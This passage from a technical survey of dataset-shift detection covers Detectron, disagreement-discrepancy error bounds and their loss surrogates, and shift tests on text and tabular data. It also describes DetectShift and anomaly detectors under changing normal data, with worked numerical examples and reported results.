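On UCI Heart Disease, Detectron and the classifier test used XGBoost, which builds many decision trees in sequence, while the other methods used a small neural network. Only the classifier test can therefore be compared with Detectron on the same base model. With ten patients, Detectron's entropy version detected 45% of shifts and the classifier test detected 15%. With 20 patients the rates were 88% and 51%, and with 50 both methods detected almost every shift. The 100 calibration results are far from independent, because all the source batches came from the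 same 120 or so held-out patients.

Ginsberg and colleagues also tested Projection Norm, a method for predicting a model's error on unlabelled data, as a shift detector on CIFAR-10.1. It detected the shift in 39% of batches of 50 images and needed batches of about 500 to detect it nearly every time.

They recommend the entropy version for its power, but the disagreement rate is easier to interpret. On both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, f was more accurate on the examples that remained after each round of disputes, so the new classifiers tended to dispute f's mistakes first.

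### Cost, overfitting and models that are too simple

A plain ensemble requires several full training runs but can then score any number of examples without further training. Detectron trains up to five classifiers for every new batch. On CIFAR-10, each classifier takes up to ten passes through the training data, so a batch needs at most 50 passes, a quarter of the 200 that Ginsberg and colleagues used to train f. Calibration on 100 source batches takes up to 5,000 passes, or 25 times the original training. The analyst can do it in advance but has to repeat it for each batch size. Training is fast on tabular data. The XGBoost model for heart disease took less than five seconds to train, so 500 such models would take under 45 minutes.

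Much less training may be enough. In an experiment with batches of 100 images from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1, ten training steps were sufficient to separate shifted from unshifted batches almost perfectly. The gap between the two groups' disagreement rates was largest after about 50 steps.

Training the new classifiers for too long makes the test worse. A large network can memorise the batch and disagree with f on every example, whether or not there is a shift. The disagreement rate then approaches 100% on both source and target batches, and the test can no longer distinguish them. Ginsberg and colleagues suggest stopping when new classifiers disagree with f on about half of a source batch, so that the rate can still be higher on shifted data.

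Detectron can also fail because its models are too simple, a problem that Ginsberg and colleagues call an underspecified function class. Suppose the true boundary between two classes is a curve, but f and every new classifier must use a straight line. If the source data almost fix the line's position, no other line will fit them and still disagree with f on distant inputs. Detectron then reports no shift, even though f may be wrong about many of those inputs. With models that can represent the right type of curve, it would detect a distant shift but not a nearby one, and with more flexible models it would detect both. Ginsberg and colleagues argue that overly simple models are less likely to be deployed because they often do badly on source data too.

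### Disagreement discrepancy

Detectron's test gives a yes-or-no answer. Rosenfeld and Garg use trained disagreement to put an upper limit on the model's error. Their disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers is

Δ(f, g) = (disagreement between f and g on the target) − (disagreement between f and g on the source)

The true labelling rule counts as a classifier as well, and f's disagreement with it is f's error. So by definition

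target error of f = source error of f + Δ(f, true rule)

The last term requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic, a classifier trained to make Δ as large as possible. They assume that the true rule's discrepancy is no larger than the critic's. This is plausible because the critic is trained to make f look as bad as possible on the target, while the true labels were not chosen for that purpose. But nobody can check the assumption directly without target labels.

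If f has a source error of 7%, and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source and 20% of target examples, then Δ is 15 points and the limit on target error is 22%. To allow for sampling error, the method adds

√( (n_S + 4n_T) × log(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

where n_S and n_T are the numbers of source and target examples, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit fails. With 10,000 examples of each and δ = 1%, this adds 3.4 points. With only 50 target examples it adds 22, so the method is of little use for the small batches on which Detectron does well.

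The critic is a linear function of either f's last-layer features or its logits. Rosenfeld and Garg tested both on 11 image datasets. These are the results for classifiers trained without domain-adversarial methods:

| Method | Average distance from true error | Predicted error at least as high as true error |
|---|---|---|
| Critic on features | 28 points | 100% of cases |
| Critic on logits | 15 points | 99% |
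| Critic on logits, no allowance for sampling error | 8 points | 76% |
| Thresholded confidence (Garg and colleagues) | 7 points | 30% |
| Average confidence | 11 points | 12% |

The critic gives safe but often loose limits on the error. The confidence-based estimates usually understate the error, although the best of them are closer to the true value than the critic's limits are.

Domain-adversarial training weakens the guarantee. It pushes a network towards features that look the same in the source and target data, so a critic that uses those features can hardly behave differently on the two, even though the true rule still can. For classifiers trained this way, the limit from the logits held in only 75% of cases, while the much looser limit from the features held in all of them.

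### A flaw in the disagreement losses

Training uses smooth losses in place of the disagreement rate. Rosenfeld and Garg replaced earlier disagreement losses with one that compares the logit of the class f predicts with the average of the other logits. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates*, proved that with more than two classes, neither this loss nor Detectron's is guaranteed to maximize the discrepancy, even with unlimited data and perfectly flexible models.

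The problem arises for inputs that occur in both distributions. Suppose there are five classes and, for some input, disagreeing with f on the target has a weight of 1 and agreeing with it on the source has a weight of 0.4. The new classifier should then disagree with f. Detectron's loss splits the weight of 1 into 0.25 for each of the other four classes. The probabilities that minimize the loss are proportional to these weights, so f's class gets 0.29 and each of the others gets 0.18. f's class still has the largest probability, so the new classifier agrees with f. This mistake occurs whenever the weight of agreement is between 0.25 and 1. For Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the range is 0.625 to 1.

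Marchant and colleagues propose a loss that depends only on the probability of f's class:

new disagreement loss = −log(1 − g's probability for f's class)

They present a proof that this loss always gives the right decision in the limit, but the proof seems to need an extra condition when there are more than two classes. In the example, the new loss also gives f's class a probability of 0.29 and does not determine how to divide the other 0.71. If the classifier divides it evenly, it still agrees with f.

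In practice, the new loss did better. Marchant and colleagues repeated the error-limit experiments on 130 combinations of shifts and models, and their loss found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. They also used it in Detectron on UCI Heart Disease, with the original five levels of severity instead of the two classes used before. The table shows how well each version separated shifted from unshifted batches, over 500 repetitions:

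| Patients | AUROC, original loss | AUROC, new loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.821 | 0.908 |
| 20 | 0.913 | 0.984 |
| 50 | 0.995 | 1.000 |

This is an independent sign that Detectron works with few examples, although it relies on the original code and one of the original datasets. The two losses are identical when there are only two classes, so the new loss would not change Detectron's results on Camelyon17 or the two-class heart data. It might improve the results on CIFAR-10.1, which has ten classes.

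### False alarms in an independent test

*Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) uses Detectron because it needs little tuning and performs best with fewer than 100 examples. Nguyen and colleagues reuse Detectron's loss in CALD, a monitor for pretrained models of tabular data, but do not include Detectron itself among their 15 baselines.

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) report a less favourable result for Detectron in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. They compared it with their own monitor, which trains a second model to recognise inputs on which the first is likely to make large errors. Although their data streams had no shift in the first 1,300 examples, Detectron raised 1,126 alarms in 1,700 cases when it had seen 100 examples, and 1,493 when it had seen 1,000. Once shifts had begun, Detectron detected 96% to 98% of the harmful ones, but about 60%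 of its alarms were false. Their monitor detected 40% to 74%, depending on the number of examples, and at most 4% of its alarms were false.

A correctly calibrated test would have raised about 85 alarms in 1,700 cases without a shift. The early alarms therefore suggest that the calibration batches did not match the stream, either because of how the researchers set up the test or because the inputs had already changed slightly. Whether the later alarms were false depends on the definition, because Amoukou and colleagues count an alarm as false if the model's errors have not increased, even if the inputs have changed.

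They illustrate the difference with a classifier that is right everywhere, including in a region without training data. When the inputs move to that region, Detectron raises an alarm, because a new classifier can match the original on the training data and still disagree with it on the new inputs. The shift is harmful by the definition of Ginsberg and colleagues, because models that do equally well on source data disagree more on the new inputs, but benign by the usual definition, because accuracy has not changed. Detectron's alarm shows that the training data do not determine the correct labels in the new region. Only labels from that region or further assumptions can show whether the original classifier is wrong there.

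## Text and tabular data

Most of the experiments described so far used images. The same tests and scores work on text and tables once every example is a list of numbers, but the source of those numbers affects which shifts a monitor can detect.

### What replaces pixels in text

A text is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and two texts seldom have the same length. A KS test or a Mahalanobis distance needs a representation of fixed size, and there are several to choose from:

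- An embedding model such as XLM-RoBERTa turns a text into several hundred numbers, and texts with similar content get similar numbers. MMD, domain classifiers and distance scores can use them as they use an image network's features.
- A classifier for the task gives class probabilities, as it does for images.
- A language model that predicts each token from the ones before it gives the whole text a likelihood, which is a single number.

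The likelihood is the product of the token probabilities, so it falls as a text gets longer. Perplexity corrects for this by averaging over the T tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × sum over t of log p(token t | earlier tokens))

For example, a sentence of ten tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a log-likelihood of −23. A review of 200 tokens, each with probability 0.2, has a lower log-likelihood of −322, although its tokens are easier to predict. Perplexity, which is higher for more unusual text, is 10 for the sentence and 5 for the review.

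### Background and semantic shift

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which depend on the label, and background features, which do not. In a review, "beautifully" is a semantic feature, while "movie" and "book" are background features. Shifts are named after the group of features they mainly change. A change from film reviews to book reviews is a background shift. A semantic shift occurs, for example, when a flight-booking assistant receives a request for meal vouchers, which belongs to none of its classes.

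Write s for the semantic features and b for the background. If b is independent of both s and the label, then

p(y|x) ∝ p(s|y) p(b|y) p(y) ∝ p(s|y) p(y)

log p(x) = log p(s) + log p(b)

Because p(b|y) is the same for every class, it cancels out of the class probabilities, so a background shift does not change an ideal classifier's confidence. Both kinds of shift change the likelihood, but the background also adds variation that can hide a semantic shift. Suppose log p(s) has a standard deviation of 1 and new classes lower its mean by 2. A score based on log p(s) alone would have an AUROC of 92%. If log p(b) has a standard deviation of 5, the full likelihood would have an AUROC of only 61%.

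Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of English datasets. They measured confidence by the maximum softmax probability of a fine-tuned RoBERTa classifier, and likelihood by the perplexity of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the source texts. The table shows ten of the pairs, with AUROC in per cent. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are datasets of sentence pairs in which the model must decide whether one sentence follows from the other.

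| Source | Target | Shift | Likelihood | Confidence | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, 5 categories | 36 other categories | semantic | 60.2 | 78.9 | – |
| DBPedia, 4 classes | 10 other classes | semantic | 75.4 | 88.8 | – |
| SST-2 (short film reviews) | IMDB (long film reviews) | background | 97.9 | 66.2 | −1.8 |
| SST-2 | Yelp (business reviews) | background | 98.7 | 57.5 | +0.6 |
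| IMDB | Yelp | background | 77.9 | 67.1 | −0.1 |
| Yelp | SST-2 | background | 98.9 | 85.9 | −9.3 |
| SNLI | RTE | background | 94.6 | 78.7 | −22.6 |
| SNLI | MNLI | background | 96.7 | 75.6 | −12.2 |
| RTE | SNLI | background | 81.2 | 45.1 | +6.9 |
| MNLI | RTE | background | 68.0 | 76.5 | −8.3 |

Likelihood did better than confidence on 11 of the 12 background pairs, and confidence did better on both semantic pairs. Two pairs are little evidence for a general rule about semantic shift, but a controlled experiment gave similar results. As Arora and colleagues moved more news categories from the source to the target, confidence got better at separating the two. In another test, they appended unrelated text to film reviews, using Wikipedia for the source and online comments for the target. Likelihood improved as the appended text got longer.

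The last column gives a reason not to use likelihood for every background shift. When the data shift from SST-2 to Yelp, perplexity separates the two sets of reviews almost perfectly, yet the classifier is slightly more accurate on the Yelp reviews. Across the 12 background pairs, the loss of accuracy correlates at about 0.75 with the AUROC of confidence and about 0.3 with the AUROC of likelihood. These correlations are rough because the pairs reuse the same six datasets.

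Both scores did badly on most of eight challenge sets that other researchers had built to expose weaknesses of language models. The AUROC of likelihood was 19.6% when the target texts contained the phrase "and true is true" five times, and 4.5% on sentence pairs that differed only by an antonym. Language models assign a high likelihood to repetitive text, much as Glow assigned high likelihoods to the smooth images of house numbers. The AUROC of confidence was between 52% and 76% on all eight sets, because a classifier that relies on a misleading cue remains confident when the cue is present.

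These results are dated. The main experiments used models with 110 and 117 million parameters. With classifiers and language models about three times as large, the classifier's confidence detected the shift from IMDB to Yelp nearly as well as the language model's likelihood did, possibly because the larger classifier had learned some background features. A large general-purpose language model that hasn't been fine-tuned on the source texts estimates how likely a text is in general, not how likely it is under p, so it may give film and restaurant reviews similar perplexity.

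### From single texts to batches of text

Arora and colleagues scored single texts, but an analyst could also average the scores over a batch. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, and the whole batch came from the target, a test on the average at a 5% false-alarm rate would reach 80% power at these batch sizes:

| Shift | Confidence | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 to Yelp | 87 reviews | 1 review |
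| Five news categories to the others | 5 articles | 47 articles |

The choice of score therefore still matters for batches, but a batch of 100 would make up for the wrong choice in both cases. A batch test can also be two-sided. An AUROC of 4.5% means that antonym pairs nearly always have lower perplexity than source pairs, so a one-sided detector fails on them. A two-sided test on the batch average would need only about two examples.

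To estimate the best achievable result, Arora and colleagues also trained something close to a domain classifier, a logistic regression on word counts that separates source from target texts, using 80% of the test data. A batch test can learn from the batch in a similar way, provided that much of it is new, whereas a per-example detector has no labelled foreign texts to learn from. The model had an AUROC of at least 96% on 13 of the 14 pairs and at least 97% on seven of the eight challenge sets. It did worse than the classifier's confidence only on the news categories, with 72% against 79%. These results suggest that domain classifiers suit text well when the batch is large, as Lopez-Paz and Oquab had found with conference papers on different topics.

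In *A Unified Framework for Dataset Shift Diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2023) ran batch tests on Amazon food reviews, using XLM-RoBERTa features and a logistic regression as the domain classifier. They created label shift by dividing the reviews unevenly between source and target. In the strongest case, the share of lowest-rated reviews rose from 12% in the source to 28% in the target, and the share of highest-rated reviews fell from 28% to 12%. The tests detected the change in the features except when the shift was small. They did not detect a change in the text within each rating, which was correct because only the proportions of ratings had changed. The experiment used 30,000 reviews, 10% of them for the test itself, so it does not show how well the tests would work on a batch of 50.

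Arora and colleagues did not run a batch test, and Maia Polo and colleagues did not score individual reviews, so their results do not show which family needs fewer examples to detect a given shift in text.

### What is different about tables

A table often has tens of columns, while an image has thousands of pixels, and each column has a meaning, such as age or amount owed. An analyst can test the columns directly, without first computing a representation, and can see which column changed when a test raises an alarm. With 20 columns, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold for each test from 0.05 to 0.0025, which reduces power only slightly.

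The columns also differ in type. A KS test suits numbers and a chi-squared test suits categories, but a joint test such as MMD needs a single measure of distance between whole rows. The analyst has to decide how many years of age count as much as the difference between "single" and "married", and the result depends on that choice.

Missing values can hide or weaken a shift. Suppose 5% of patient records lack a cholesterol value in the source and 30% in the target, and the software fills each gap with the median. If the gaps occur at random, the largest difference between the two cumulative distributions is 0.125, which is too small for a KS test to detect with 100 records from each side. The share of missing values, which a separate indicator column can record, differs by 25 percentage points, or 4.7 standard errors. Indicator columns take little computation, and a monitor should test them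 before any gaps are filled.

Many tabular models are ensembles of decision trees, such as random forests and XGBoost. They output class probabilities but have no last layer of learned features, so the feature-based Mahalanobis distance and ViM can't be used. Tests on predictions still apply, and so do disagreement detectors, as the XGBoost results on heart disease showed. A two-class model gives only one informative output, because one probability determines the other.

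### How much accuracy tabular models lose

Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, collected 15 real prediction tasks with two classes each. They divided every dataset by a known attribute, tuned gradient-boosted trees on the source, and measured the change in accuracy on the target. These are seven of the tasks:

| Prediction | Source and target differ in | Change in accuracy (points) |
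|---|---|---|
| Pupil's next answer is correct | school | −34.5 |
| Customer repays a home-equity loan | estimated risk level | −22.6 |
| Person has public health insurance | disability status | −14.5 |
| College has a low completion rate | type of institution | −11.2 |
| Patient returns to hospital within 30 days | source of admission | −5.9 |
| Person has diabetes | race | −4.5 |
| Worker has a high income | region | −1.3 |

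The median drop in accuracy across all 15 tasks was 5.1 points. Gardner and colleagues selected tasks on which accuracy fell, so this figure does not estimate the effect of a typical shift. None of the 19 methods they compared, including those designed to withstand shift, consistently beat the boosted trees.

Larger losses were associated with larger changes in class proportions (correlation of about 0.7). The four tasks at the top of the table had the largest changes. Gardner and colleagues found no clear relation between the loss and their measures of covariate shift or concept shift.

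The correlation may be partly arithmetic. Suppose a model recognises 40% of positive cases and 95% of negative ones. If positives rise from 10% to 40% of all cases, its accuracy falls from 89.5% to 73%, even though its accuracy within each class is unchanged. The finding is still a reason to monitor the predictions of tabular models, since those predictions respond to class proportions. But most real shifts, including these, mix several kinds of change, so they fall outside black-box shift detection's guarantee for pure label shift. Gardner and colleagues did not test any detectors.

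### Changes that no single column shows

Testing one column at a time has a serious blind spot. Take two columns that contain only zeros and ones, independent of each other in the source and always equal in the target:

| First column | Second column | Share of source | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 25% | 50% |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 50% |

Each column is half ones in both distributions, so a test on either column alone rejects no more often than its false-positive rate, however many rows it has. A chi-squared test on the four combinations detects the shift easily. With 100 rows from each distribution and counts equal to their expected values, the statistic is 66.7 and the p-value is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴.

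The shift's effect on the model's predictions depends on how the model uses the columns. If the model predicts "yes" only when the columns differ, the share of "yes" falls from half to zero, and a test on the predictions detects the change. If the model uses only the first column, its predictions keep the same distribution.

Testing every pair of columns takes 1,225 tests for 50 columns and misses changes that appear only in groups of three. A joint test can detect changes in any group of columns, provided that it can represent them. In this example, a logistic regression on the two raw columns cannot separate source from target, but a two-level decision tree reaches 75% accuracy because every row whose columns differ must come from the source.

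Pullu and colleagues found the same weakness on standard artificial data streams in which the relation between the label and the inputs changes but the inputs do not. They included the label as a column alongside the inputs. On two of the five types of stream, KS tests on each column detected nothing, while MMD detected the change every time.

They then tried joint tests on a table of 137.5 million rows from an online retailer's recommendation system. Ordinary MMD compares every pair of rows, which is impossible at this size. Random Fourier features avoid the comparison by giving each row x a list of D numbers:

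zⱼ(x) = √(2/D) × cos(wⱼ · x + bⱼ)

The weights wⱼ come from a normal distribution whose spread depends on the kernel's bandwidth, and the offsets bⱼ are uniform between 0 and 2π. The sum of zⱼ(a) zⱼ(b) over all j approximates the Gaussian kernel. MMD² is then roughly the squared distance between the mean lists of the reference sample and the batch, and computing time grows only in proportion to the number of rows. With 200 features, comparing a batch of 2.75 million rows took 2.7 seconds on a computing cluster. Exact MMD took 36 seconds on subsamples of 3,000 rows.

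Pullu and colleagues created the shift artificially by giving each row a label that depended at first on how similar two products' pictures were and later on how similar their texts were. They included this label in the test. In the strong setting, which changed about a quarter of the labels in a fully shifted batch, the test detected 80% of shifted batches with a false-alarm rate of 3%. In the weak setting, which changed about 1.4% of the labels, it detected none. Each setting had one run of 50 batches for each of four patterns of change over time, such as sudden or gradual. They did not repeat any of the runs, so these rates are uncertain.

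The experiment shows that a joint test can run at this scale, but not that one was needed to detect this shift. The new rule also made positive labels more common, by about ten percentage points in the strong setting and 0.6 in the weak one. With 100,000 reference rows, even 0.6 points is more than four standard errors. Comparing the label column alone might therefore have detected the weak shift that the joint test missed, unless the share of positives normally varies by more than that between batches.

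KS tests on individual columns raised an alarm for every batch, whether or not it had shifted. Two columns of identification numbers, one with about 5.9 million distinct values, caused these alarms. The reference sample and the batches came from different parts of the table, so these numbers always differed. An analyst can prevent such alarms by leaving out identifiers or by drawing both samples the same way.

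### Combining tests on columns and predictions

Since column tests and prediction tests miss different shifts, a monitor can run both. *Ensembling Shift Detectors* (Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, 2021) evaluated this combination on 21 tabular datasets with ten types of simulated shift. For each dataset, they trained a random forest on 1,000 rows and compared up to 2,000 source rows with an equal number of target rows.

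Their combined detector runs KS tests on the columns and on the forest's class probabilities, with a Bonferroni correction for using two tests. They set the significance level for each dataset by running the detector on 100 random splits of the source data and taking the 5% quantile of the resulting p-values. For prediction tests on two-class datasets, the adapted level averaged 0.089, compared with the usual Bonferroni level of 0.025. The correction alone would explain a rise to 0.05, because the two class probabilities sum to 1 and testing both is redundant. The rest may come from ties, which make KS tests conservative and occur because a random forest's probabilities take few distinct values.

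The table gives the share of shifts detected with 1,000 rows on each side:

| Shift | Predictions | Columns | Domain classifier | Columns and predictions, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the majority class removed | 23% | 11% | 0% | 34% |
| Only one minority class kept | 60% | 55% | 46% | 73% |
| Weak noise | 74% | 96% | 100% | 99% |
| Adversarial changes (boundary attack) | 72% | 77% | 70% | 98% |
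| Rows far from the average removed | 4% | 20% | 10% | 34% |
| Rows selected for closeness to the minority class | 44% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Prediction tests were the best single detectors when class proportions changed, and column-based methods did best when the selection of rows depended on their features. Over all ten shifts, column tests were 69% accurate at 1,000 rows and prediction tests were 54% accurate. The order was reversed on images, because a single pixel often carries much less information than a column in a table.

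The combined detector reached 75%, but it both combined the tests and adapted the significance level, whereas the single tests in the table kept the usual level. When rows far from the average were removed, the tests on the predictions and the columns could together account for at most 24% of detections at the usual level, so at least ten of the 34 points must come from the adapted level. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also report that adapting the level alone made both single tests more sensitive.

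Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt averaged the p-values of five runs and counted a detection if the average was below the significance level. This rule is much stricter than a single test at the 5% level, because with no shift, five independent p-values average less than 0.05 only about once in 120,000 attempts. In normal use, the same detectors would therefore detect more shifts than these rates show.

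### Monitoring what the model uses

A column can change a great deal without affecting a model that ignores it. Feature attributions offer a way to leave such columns out. An attribution method divides each prediction among the columns, and Shapley values are a common choice. For a linear model with independent columns, the attribution of column j is

attributionⱼ = weightⱼ × (value in column j − average of column j)

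A column with zero weight always has an attribution of zero, so a change in it cannot cause an alarm. A row's attributions add up to the difference between its prediction and the average prediction.

*Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) compares a model's feature attributions, which explain how much each feature contributes to a prediction, on training data and on new data, and calls a difference "explanation shift". Suppose a credit model adds income and subtracts debt, each with a weight of 1, and both rise by 10,000 for every customer. The predictions stay the same, so a test on them would miss the change. A test on attributions would detect it, because the attributions of income rise by 10,000 and those of debt fall by 10,000.

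Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift, a change in the distribution of a model's feature attributions, indicates changes in model behaviour more sensitively than shift in the data does. Because the attributions are a function of the row, they cannot contain more information about a shift than the row itself. Any gain must come from removing variation that the model ignores or from putting the rest into a form that a test can use more easily.

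### Naming the type of shift

If the analyst has labels for some of the target data, they can also find out what kind of shift has occurred. Maia Polo and colleagues developed DetectShift for this. It measures every change with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from source to target, which splits in two ways:

total shift = shift in inputs + shift in labels given inputs

total shift = shift in class proportions + shift in inputs within classes

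A domain classifier can estimate these terms. If the source and target samples are the same size, its output f(x) gives the log-ratio log(f(x) / (1 − f(x))), and the average of this over held-out target rows estimates the divergence of the inputs. If the classifier also receives the label, the same average estimates the total shift, and subtraction then gives the conditional terms. For the two columns above, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69, for both columns together and zero for either column alone.

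Each question also has its own test:

| Question | How the method simulates "no change" | Target labels needed |
|---|---|---|
| Have the inputs changed? | shuffle which rows count as source and target | no |
| Have the class proportions changed? | shuffle in the same way | yes |
| Have the inputs within classes changed? | shuffle separately within each class | yes |
| Have the labels given the inputs changed? | replace target labels with draws from a fitted model | yes |

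The last test controls its false-alarm rate only approximately, because the rate depends on how good the fitted model is. Without target labels, an analyst can use only the test in the first row, which does not identify the type of shift.

Maia Polo and colleagues applied the method to monthly credit records from Brazil between August 2019 and May 2020, using five features and 20,000 people per month. The label was whether a person would fall 30 days behind on a debt in the following three months. The shift in inputs grew steadily from the start. From February 2020, when the label period began to cover the pandemic, shifts in the labels, both overall and given the inputs, made up a larger part of the total shift. Maia Polo and colleagues speculate that relief measures such as longer payment periods were responsible. Because the label covers the following three months, a lender could not have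 run this analysis on February's data until May.

### Anomaly scores when normal data move

Per-example detectors for tables usually search for anomalies, such as a fraudulent payment among ordinary ones. They learn from normal rows and flag rows that do not fit. Huang, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Normality Shifts*, sort them into four families:

- One-class methods draw a boundary around the normal rows and flag whatever falls outside.
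- Density and clustering methods flag rows in sparsely populated regions.
- Reconstruction methods compress a row, rebuild it and use the error as the score.
- Self-supervised methods train a model on an artificial task with normal rows, and flag rows on which it fails.

All of them assume that the distribution of normal data stays the same. Suppose the scores of normal payments follow N(0, 1) and the threshold flags 5% of them. Suppose also that 1% of all payments are fraudulent, with scores 3 higher on average. If a new group of customers then raises the average normal score by 1, the same threshold flags 26% of normal payments, and the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent falls from 16% to 3%.

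Flagging a fixed share of rows, such as the highest-scoring 1%, keeps the number of alarms constant. But if some customers have moved, their ordinary payments may be flagged in place of frauds.

Retraining on the new rows carries the opposite risk, because they include unlabelled anomalies that the model may learn to treat as normal. Huang and colleagues therefore rank the new rows by anomaly score and adapt the model using only the most clearly normal and most clearly anomalous ones. They train it to reconstruct the normal rows well and prevent it from learning the anomalous ones. But the shift has already distorted the scores, so the normal rows that have moved furthest are the most likely to be mistaken for anomalies. They tested the method on 15 datasets with simulated shifts, so it is unclear how it handles gradual changes in a real customer base.

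An analyst can catch either problem before it grows by running a batch test on the scores. In the example, 100 ordinary payments produce about five alarms before the shift, with a standard deviation of 2.2, and about 26 after it. Either a wave of fraud or a change in the customers could cause such a jump, and checking a random sample of the flagged payments would show which.
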